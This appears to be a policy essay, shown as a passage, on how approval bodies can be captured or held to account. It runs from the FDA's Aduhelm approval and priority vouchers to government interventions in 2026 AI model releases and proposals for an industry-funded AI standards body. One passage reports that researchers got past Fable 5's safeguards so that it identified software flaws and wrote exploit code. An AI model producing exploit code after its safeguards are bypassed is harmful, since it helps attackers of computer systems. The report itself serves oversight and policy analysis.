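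Backchecks need not be very expensive. If a repeat visit in Gujarat cost as much as an audit, about $900, checking one audit in five would add about $180 per plant.

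## Procedures that expose a compromised approval

Backchecks work when someone can repeat a measurement. Many approvals depend instead on judgements about which honest experts may disagree, such as whether mixed trial results show that a drug works. An approval body can still require its officials to record how they decided. The record is useful even if nobody knows whether an official had a conflict of interest, and it can also expose an official who sincerely came to see the evidence as the applicant does.

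### Eight procedures

- Published criteria: the body states what evidence it will accept before it receives the application. If it later accepts something weaker, outsiders can see the change.
- Contact logs: officials record every meeting, call and substantive email with an applicant, so that others can see who had unusual access.
- Separate teams: staff who help an applicant to plan or analyse its tests do not decide on the application. Otherwise they would partly be judging their own work.
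- Outside advisory votes: experts from outside the body answer a set question in public. They may have financial ties of their own, as the studies of FDA committee votes found.
- Written reasons: the decision-maker explains how the evidence met the criteria, and a later reader can check each step.
- Recorded dissent: staff who disagree put their objections on file, where a superior cannot easily ignore them.
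- Third-party appeal: someone other than the applicant can ask a separate body to reconsider an approval.
- Review after approval: the body examines later evidence and can withdraw its consent.

### Aduhelm's halted trials

Aduhelm is an antibody that Biogen developed to clear amyloid plaque, a build-up of protein, from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both of its large final trials because an independent committee monitoring the data found them unlikely to succeed. Biogen then argued that a new analysis of the incomplete data could show a benefit.

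*The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), a staff report on an 18-month investigation by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, describes a conversation that followed in May 2019, at a conference in Philadelphia. Biogen's head of research discussed the findings with Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, and Dunn suggested a formal meeting. The FDA says such conversations are common. The public learned of this one two years later from the news site STAT.

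The formal meeting on 14 June 2019 did produce minutes. They record an agreement to analyse the data together in a "working group", although the FDA considered the data incomplete and partly contradictory.

Under FDA guidance, staff were supposed to archive records of meetings and "substantive" calls, but the guidance did not define "substantive." Over the next year, the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. Congressional staff had to reconstruct that total from lists both sides supplied, and the true number is still unknown. At least 66 calls and email exchanges had no official record. FDA staff also did not archive the records of all the working group's meetings, which Biogen kept and emailed to the agency.

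A complete log would have taken only about 19 hours over the year, at ten minutes for each of the 115 entries.

The FDA also did not separate the people who helped Biogen from the people who judged its application. Dunn took part in at least 45 of the working group's meetings, his office later recommended approval, and he sent Biogen the approval letter. The agency's statisticians might have provided a check. In September 2019 one of them concluded that the evidence of effectiveness was not substantial enough, but from about October, after they had raised concerns, the working group stopped inviting them.

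An internal FDA review found that the agency's collaboration with the company "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was appropriate because patients had so few treatments. More than six million Americans have Alzheimer's, and close help from a regulator could rescue a useful drug from a badly run trial. These are good reasons to help the company, but they don't justify letting the staff who helped decide whether to approve the drug.

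### The advisory committee votes

In November 2020 the FDA put the evidence to a committee of outside experts. The agency and the company normally write separate briefing documents for such a committee, but this time the FDA and Biogen wrote one together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen could read the FDA's responses in advance. In October the FDA asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the agency had drafted for its own section into the company's section.

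The statisticians first saw the joint document two or three days before their comments were due. The internal review later concluded that the document seemed to favour approval, and that a joint document was inappropriate when the FDA's own reviewers disagreed so much.

None of the committee's 11 members recommended approval, even though the applicant had helped write the briefing. The outside vote was therefore a strong check in this case.

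### The FDA changes the test

The committee had considered only standard approval, which requires evidence that a drug helps patients. An internal council of FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback on 7 April 2021. Within three weeks the FDA told Biogen it was considering accelerated approval instead. This route lets the agency rely on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For Aduhelm, the measure was a reduction in amyloid.

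The FDA departed from its own published criteria. Its 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's said there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that effects on biomarkers would predict a benefit. Dunn had told the advisory committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. The FDA never asked the committee or the internal council about accelerated approval.

In its defence, the FDA says that it drew on data from three drug programmes, two of them for other drugs that clear amyloid, and that some of these data were not available in November. New evidence is a legitimate reason to change a criterion. But the agency could have reconvened the committee to examine that evidence, and it had not revised the guidance by the time the investigation ended.

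At a meeting on 26 April, most of the senior officials supported accelerated approval. The director of the Office of Biostatistics dissented, arguing that the evidence did not justify any kind of approval. The FDA's published decision memorandum records this objection, so outsiders could see that the agency's chief statistical reviewers had not changed their minds. The FDA still granted the approval on 7 June 2021.

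Three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

### Who could act on the evidence

Public Citizen, a consumer group, wrote to the FDA in December 2020 and January 2021 asking for an investigation of the agency's work with Biogen. These letters prompted the internal review, which finished on 30 May, eight days before the approval. The review recommended better records and limits on joint briefing documents, but it became public only with the congressional report in December 2022 because the FDA did not publish it. Democrats chaired both committees behind that report, but the FDA's own review had already reached several of the same conclusions.

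Those who paid for drugs had more power. Several insurers, major hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to add Aduhelm to their lists of approved medicines. Biogen had estimated that sales could peak at $18 billion a year, but its revenue from the drug in 2021 was $3 million. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had estimated that Medicare patients would make up more than 85% of its market.

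Accelerated approval also required a further trial to confirm that the drug helped patients, but the FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the trial, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The trial therefore never established whether the drug helped patients. Congress had already responded to the wider problem in December 2022 by letting the FDA require companies to start such trials before receiving accelerated approval.

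Later trials of other drugs that clear amyloid do not settle whether the FDA was wrong about it. Lecanemab slowed patients' decline in a large trial in 2022, but Roche's gantenerumab failed in two trials the same year. The procedural evidence supports the narrower criticism that the FDA approved Aduhelm on an argument its outside advisers never had a chance to test.

### Senior officials and very fast reviews

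In June 2025 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced "national priority vouchers", which promised companies a review within one or two months instead of the usual ten-month goal. Congress had not authorised the programme.

The FDA's vouchers went to drugs that served national interests. According to BioCentury's *Makary’s priority pathway charts new territory, linking regulatory decisions to national security*, the criteria had no direct link to patients' benefit, and it was unprecedented for a political appointee to help choose the drugs. Vague criteria make favouritism hard to detect, because almost any choice can satisfy them. In April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and the agency announced three vouchers within six days (CSPI, 2026).

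A council of senior officials discussed each voucher drug. The commissioner chaired it but did not vote on approvals. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* says review teams make independent recommendations and the decision stays with the relevant FDA centre. But Public Citizen quotes a February 2026 FDA slide saying the management chain "may override" under existing procedures. Both can be true, since the heads of the centres sat on the council.

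That month Representative Jake Auchincloss complained that the FDA had not released financial disclosure forms for eight senior officials with votes in the programme. Several senior staff had refused to sign off on voucher approvals because of legal concerns, according to The Independent's *House lawmaker raises new concerns over FDA's ultra-fast drug review program* (2026).

In the best-documented dispute, officials blocked a wider approval that Sanofi wanted for its diabetes drug Tzield. FDA reviewers told the council that the main trial supported accelerated approval because it showed a significant effect on a surrogate endpoint. They also presented data on safety risks, including serious infections and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The council voted three times between October 2025 and April 2026. In February, Makary and two other senior officials attended a separate briefing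 with only a small group from the review team.

In June 2026 Michael Davis, the new acting head of the FDA's drug centre, filed a memo about the Tzield case. It describes how his predecessor, Tracy Beth Høeg, repeatedly overruled career scientists and failed to document the evidence for her decisions, according to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026). This is her successor's account, and Høeg may have had sound safety concerns, but if she did, written reasons would have protected her. In the Aduhelm case, readers can at least compare the dissent with the arguments of those who overruled it.

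The memo appeared only after Høeg, Makary and two other officials closely involved in the programme had left their posts. If a rule required any official who overrules reviewers to file reasons before the decision takes effect, the record of those reasons would not depend on the official's successors.

Speed makes these procedures harder to follow. Peter Stein, who drafted the FDA's plan to fix the problems it found in the Aduhelm review, called the voucher pilot's one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*). At a public hearing in June, Lowell Schiller of the University of Southern California asked the FDA to set clear rules for choosing and evaluating voucher drugs (Schiller (2026), in *Comments on the Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*). By November the agency had quietly shelved the pilot, according to Liu (2026),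 in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

### Publishing refusals

The FDA has long published its reviews of the drugs it approves, but usually kept its refusal letters secret. In July 2025 it released about 200 of them, and in September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly. It paused publication in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned against the policy on behalf of an unnamed drug company. In July 2026 it posted 14 more letters, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*, but by November publication appeared to have stopped again.

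When the FDA doesn't publish its refusal letters, investors and patients have to rely on the company's own account of the refusal. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, says companies' press releases often don't quite match the letters. Publishing the letters also helps outsiders spot a refusal that the evidence does not support.

The main objection is that publishing refusal letters can reveal trade secrets. A letter may explain what further evidence would satisfy the FDA, and a rival can use this without paying for the failed attempt. The petition said that one letter gave competitors "a roadmap" to approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. Jungman also thinks publishing some letters is illegal, because FDA rules treat even the existence of an application as confidential. The agency has proposed changing that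 rule.

The petitioner wants companies to have notice and ten days to contest publication, according to BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump*. That seems a reasonable compromise if the FDA makes the final decision on what to remove, because a company that could veto publication would have a reason to hide the most damaging passages.

### Delay and defensive refusals

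Records can also make officials too cautious. Someone who approves a drug over a written dissent knows that the dissent will resurface if the drug harms people, and regulators already have other reasons to hold back. Publishing only the reasons for approvals makes this worse, while publishing the reasons for refusals too makes officials defend both kinds of decision.

Third-party appeals are likely to cause the most delay. Suppose opponents appeal against 20 drug approvals a year, each appeal keeps the drug off the market for six months, and two appeals succeed. Patients then lose a combined nine years of access to the 18 sound drugs. Many appeals might come from competitors, who profit from the delay even if they lose. One remedy is to let a product stay on sale during an appeal unless the appeal body finds a serious risk. This works less well for products that can do irreversible harm within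 a few months.

### When disclosure is not enough

Even a full public record may change nothing if the people who understand it cannot challenge the decision. A company whose application the FDA refuses can seek a hearing and then go to court, but outsiders who object to an approval usually have to show that it injured them, a requirement called standing. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors and medical groups who sued neither used nor prescribed the drug and could not show that the rules injured them.

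Anyone may petition the FDA, but the petition goes to the agency that made the decision. Public Citizen had the skill to see the problem with Aduhelm before the approval but could only write letters. A patient who paid for a useless drug might have standing, but would probably lack the money and expertise to contest a statistical analysis. Neither could do much if the evidence were secret, as some AI test results are.

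Medicare had the expertise to assess Aduhelm and the power to refuse to pay for it. Many products have no such buyer, so their approvals need another check, such as a small independent panel that can read the whole file, including the contact log and any dissents, and order the approval body to reconsider. To limit delay, the panel could take only cases in which the body had overruled its own reviewers, overruled its outside advisers, or changed its criteria after the application arrived. Aduhelm would have qualified on all three grounds.

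## Government decisions on AI releases

No US federal statute requires a company to get government consent before releasing an AI model. In June 2026 the government nevertheless used an export-control order to force one company to withdraw two models, and another company held back its newest model at the government's request.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about cybersecurity, because frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) had become good at finding flaws in software. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary testing programme, which works roughly like this:

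1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, uses classified tests to decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that definition. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

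Section 3(c) of the order adds that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing. The order gives officials no new power to block a release, but section 5 preserves their powers under other laws. Section 5 also gives companies no right they could enforce in court, so a developer that felt mistreated under the programme could not sue on the basis of the order.

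Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May, but postponed signing because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). If so, the industry influenced the testing programme before it existed, though the report does not show which changes the callers asked for.

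The administration finished the framework by early August and planned to discuss it with companies, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had not published the framework by 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so.

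### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21pm, the company received an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, which in effect recalled them from the American market too.

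According to Anthropic, the directive contained no details of the security concern. The company later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

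An outsider cannot easily judge between them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but it published its tests, and the directive it received contained no technical findings to compare with those tests. US government testers and the UK's AI Security Institute had also spent weeks helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Either the Amazon report revealed something they had missed, or officials applied a stricter standard after the release than before it.

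On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

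The Commerce Department had therefore become an approval body for this model, at least for 18 days. It did so under an export law, without the published criteria or outside advisers that a drug company could expect.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies.

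It is unclear how much say officials had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but couldn't share how the White House was deciding.

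The Commerce Department's testing centre then ran further tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official denied any approval, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

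The June order requires no permission, as the official said. But OpenAI received the government's request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor to switch off its best models. OpenAI said it had agreed because this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks, and that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. A company in that position doesn't know what would happen if it refused, and it could lose a great deal.

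### Licensing without published criteria

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order, though officially voluntary, created a licensing system in practice. Ball has a tie to OpenAI, and his essay opens with a disclaimer that it does not represent the company's views. He mainly objects that nobody, including the officials who decided, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. He expected those officials to refuse every request until they had a safety standard, because without one they had no basis for feeling safe.

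Part of this soon proved wrong, because officials cleared both companies' models by early July, about a month before they finished the framework. But his complaint about unknown requirements still applied in September, when the criteria existed but remained confidential.

Ball accepts that the risks are serious and that the government had to act. He also explains that delay matters so much to developers because a frontier model recovers much of its cost in the first few months, before rivals catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts 26 weeks, a two-week delay uses up about 8% of it. Officials who can impose such a delay without giving reasons have considerable power over a company, which gives the company a reason to please them in ways unrelated to safety.

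The government was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which limited military agencies' and contractors' use of its products (Fortune, 2026). A few months later, Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI received a request.

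This sequence does not prove retaliation. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the bypass, whereas GPT-5.6 had not come out, so the cases called for different responses. Other parts of the government, including the NSA, also kept working with Anthropic during the dispute, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). With published criteria, Anthropic could have shown that officials had departed from them, or officials could have shown that they would have treated any company the same way.

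### A testing centre with $10 million a year

A small part of the Commerce Department does most of the government's technical work on these releases. The administration renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. It has no power of its own to block a model. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, which by May 2026 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

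*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that the centre describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. That is an odd role for an independent examiner, who sometimes has to upset the companies a good contact would keep happy. A company that dislikes the centre's findings can also stop cooperating.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search GPT-5.6 automatically for ways around its safeguards. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, repeating that one search would cost about a tenth of the centre's annual budget.

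Developers fill some of this gap themselves. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to provide staff to work alongside government evaluators, a "significant compute allocation" for government testing, and evaluation tools. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. The help probably improves the tests, and evaluators need experts who know the model. But it also makes the testers depend on the applicant for equipment as well as information, and the applicant can withdraw the help, which it could not do with a levy set by law.

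OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Drug companies had a similar reason to pay for more FDA reviewers, because an understaffed examiner delays every company it reviews. Public money would serve the companies' interest in speed without making the centre beholden to any of them.

Money alone would not solve the technical problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that no standard way yet exists to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. If an agent books a flight, a tester who checks only the finished booking may miss a serious mistake made earlier in the process. A centre that has to invent its own test methods will find it hard to contradict a developer that knows the system far better.

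### Directors who did not last

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one who, according to Ball, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and fired him within days. Neither Ball's essay nor the Associated Press gives a reason for the dismissal. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been doubling as acting director.

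It is reasonable to worry when the person who tests a developer's models used to work for that developer. The usual remedy is a rule that applicants can read beforehand, such as New Jersey's three-year bar on hiring from casinos. A rule that strict would leave few qualified candidates here, because few people outside the developers have experience with frontier models. Recusal from a former employer's models might be enough if someone else at the centre had the skill to test them. A director who sees a predecessor fired within days, with no public explanation, learns only that the post is insecure.

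In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Publishing is one of the few ways a body without a veto can influence a release.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in November that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but an informal arrangement is harder to defend than a formal one because it leaves no clear record of who asked for a change.

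### Officials, advisers and the race to lead

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

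The force has something close to a dual mandate. Trump gave it the tasks of ensuring that the United States "continues to lead the World" in AI and protecting Americans' interests. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and argued that being first would help the country deal with other risks. If the force advises on a release, a delay will count against the first task. The force's position is closer to the Atomic Energy Commission's than to a safety regulator's, although Trump's announcement gave it no power to approve models.

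Clayton's past jobs do not suggest a financial stake in AI. He was a Wall Street lawyer whose clients included Goldman Sachs and Barclays, then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. He therefore has fewer ties to developers than a recruit from Silicon Valley would, but he will have to rely on others to explain the evidence.

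Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI "czar", is a clearer example of a conflict of interest. In 2025 the White House gave him ethics waivers that let him work on cryptocurrency and AI policy while keeping some related investments. Sacks has rejected claims that he used the post to benefit himself. He has since stepped down but sits on Trump's technology advisory council. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to many AI developers, also advises the president.

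Either man could create a problem without favouring a particular developer. Huang, for example, gains when the whole industry builds and sells more, so he benefits from looser rules for everyone. He could be neutral between OpenAI and Anthropic and still oppose delaying a release by either. Federal conflict-of-interest law offers limited help because it applies to government officials, not business leaders who informally advise the president.

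The government could also acquire a financial interest of its own. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. If it held a similar stake in an AI developer, it would gain whenever it cleared that company's models, and perhaps also when it delayed a rival's. Recusing individual officials could not solve this, because the interest would belong to the government as a whole.

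### The European Commission and the UK institute

The European Commission has clearer legal powers than any American agency. Under the EU's AI Act, developers do not need permission to release a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task), but they must notify the Commission about the most powerful models and assess and reduce their risks.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

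This enforcement comes after release, so the Commission is not quite an approval body. But a developer that expects a recall has a reason to settle the Commission's doubts before launch. The Act states in advance what developers must do, which was the main thing missing in Washington. A panel of scientists, who must be independent of AI providers, can also warn the Commission about a model, so not all of its advice comes from applicants. The Commission's weakness is that it also promotes Europe's AI industry, so it has to encourage investment and police the firms that invest.

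Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department and has no legal power to stop a release. It tests models with the developers' agreement and advises on what it finds. A company gains less by influencing an adviser than by influencing someone with a veto, and British taxpayers pay for the institute's larger budget. But the institute needs developers to give it access to their models, and they can refuse or release a model against its advice.

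### A commission or an aviation-style agency

Several proposals would give the United States a statutory regulator. The most modest is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Hawley told Roll Call (2026) that the bill would make reporting and monitoring mandatory. Developers could no longer withhold a model from testing, but the testers would still work for a cabinet secretary.

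Sunstein would go further and create an AI Regulatory Commission with five members and a chair. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules and impose civil penalties. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. He leaves open whether it should license models and whether AI companies should have to fund it.

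An emergency power like this would suit a case such as Fable 5. The commission's five members would have to discuss the order, and Anthropic could ask a judge to examine the evidence behind it. Without licensing, though, the commission could act only if it learned of a danger in time, so its rules on reporting would matter more than its size. If a handful of developers funded the commission, even through a compulsory levy, it would depend heavily on each of them.

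Anthropic has also asked for legislation that would let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", with the same rules for every frontier developer. Its support is notable because the rules would apply to it too, but Stigler's theory is a reason for some caution, since requirements that an established developer can afford may keep out a smaller one.

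*Certified Safe* takes aviation licensing as its model, which is one version of such a process. An AI agency built this way would publish its safety standards, decide before release whether a model met them, and have to explain any refusal under those standards. Officials could no longer negotiate access customer by customer under a secret standard. But the standards would be hard to write, because Ball may well be right that one written today could be out of date within months.

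A commission makes it harder for a company to win approval by persuading one person, as it might at the aviation agency, which has a single administrator. Licensing requires the developer to show that a release is safe, whereas a commission without that power would have to find the danger itself. Congress could combine the two by giving a five-member commission the power to license.

Neither structure would protect the regulator much from the president. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the members of Sunstein's commission at will, and the aviation administrator has no stronger protection. Sunstein would also have the commission consult the defense secretary in some cases. That makes sense for military risks, but it would let the Pentagon advise on decisions about a company it has a contract dispute with. Published criteria and court review would help more,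 because a developer could use them to challenge an order that had no technical basis.

A wrongful approval is harder to challenge than a wrongful refusal, since the developer has no reason to complain and outsiders may never see the test results. As the 737 MAX showed, an agency can have full licensing power and still miss a serious safety problem. An AI regulator with $10 million a year and borrowed computing power would be in a worse position, whatever its legal form.

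## An AI standards body funded by the laboratories

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test AI models. It would have far more money than the Commerce Department's centre has, but most of that money would come from the AI laboratories whose models it tested. Hassabis wanted the federal government to oversee the body, but by late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a version without government oversight.

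### What Hassabis proposed

The proposal is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests a similar body for AI, which would work roughly like this:

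1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold score. A developer whose model passes the threshold becomes a "Frontier Lab", and everyone else is exempt.
2. At first, these laboratories voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States, even if it is foreign or its developer gives it away.

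Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. It would at first consult the laboratories when developing its tests. Later it would write secret tests, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

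The essay says only that the board should include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, which two or three seats could satisfy. The stronger promise of an independent majority comes from the Axios interview *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hassabis also said in the interview that he hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

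"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a laboratory that handed over a model two days before release would still comply. The essay also does not say who decides when the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If the laboratories have a say, they can keep the system voluntary by finding fault with the tests. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, asked for a clear roadmap from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one.

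Hassabis's rivals prefer other forms of oversight. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from the day the agency starts work. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants an American-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify both countries and companies and use access to AI models and markets to make them comply.

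### The federal plan and its private successor

Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a plan for a body like FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the SEC would supervise the body. Two months later, the law professor Stavros Gadinis described the Treasury's version as a body that would report to a Treasury official instead of the SEC. Neither version went ahead. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

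OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

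The companies have tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to reports that Stan summarised but had not verified. The reports do not explain what the authority could do to a company that ignored it. As of early December 2026, there was no reliable report that it had opened.

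Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August. He remains chair of DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

In the meantime, the White House has relied on the voluntary accord that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies signed in September. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord leaves each company to regulate itself and creates no joint body.

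The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises this flexibility and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that broke its public promises. The threat of punishment would deter a company only if its promises were specific enough to break. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026) that the arrangement was "no substitute for hard law".

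Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already set up a joint body in 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, to advance safety research and share good practice (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). Its members can release anything without its consent, so it is not an approval body. The new authority may have little more control over releases unless it can impose penalties large enough to matter to a laboratory.

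### How FINRA is built

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It licenses people who sell securities, writes rules for their firms and monitors trading for manipulation. A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to join, so it cannot escape a strict decision by resigning.

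Its board has usually had 22 members: ten from the industry, eleven "public governors" and the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. Public governors must outnumber industry governors and may not have significant business ties to brokers. But the board itself appoints the public governors, so a board that had become too friendly to the industry could choose like-minded successors.

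The SEC approves most of FINRA's new rules before they take effect, can rewrite existing ones and can remove FINRA's directors for misconduct. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, which reviews the case afresh, and finally to a federal court. The reported plan for the AI authority keeps the industry funding but has no supervisor like the SEC, which allows outsiders to overrule FINRA.

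### FINRA's record

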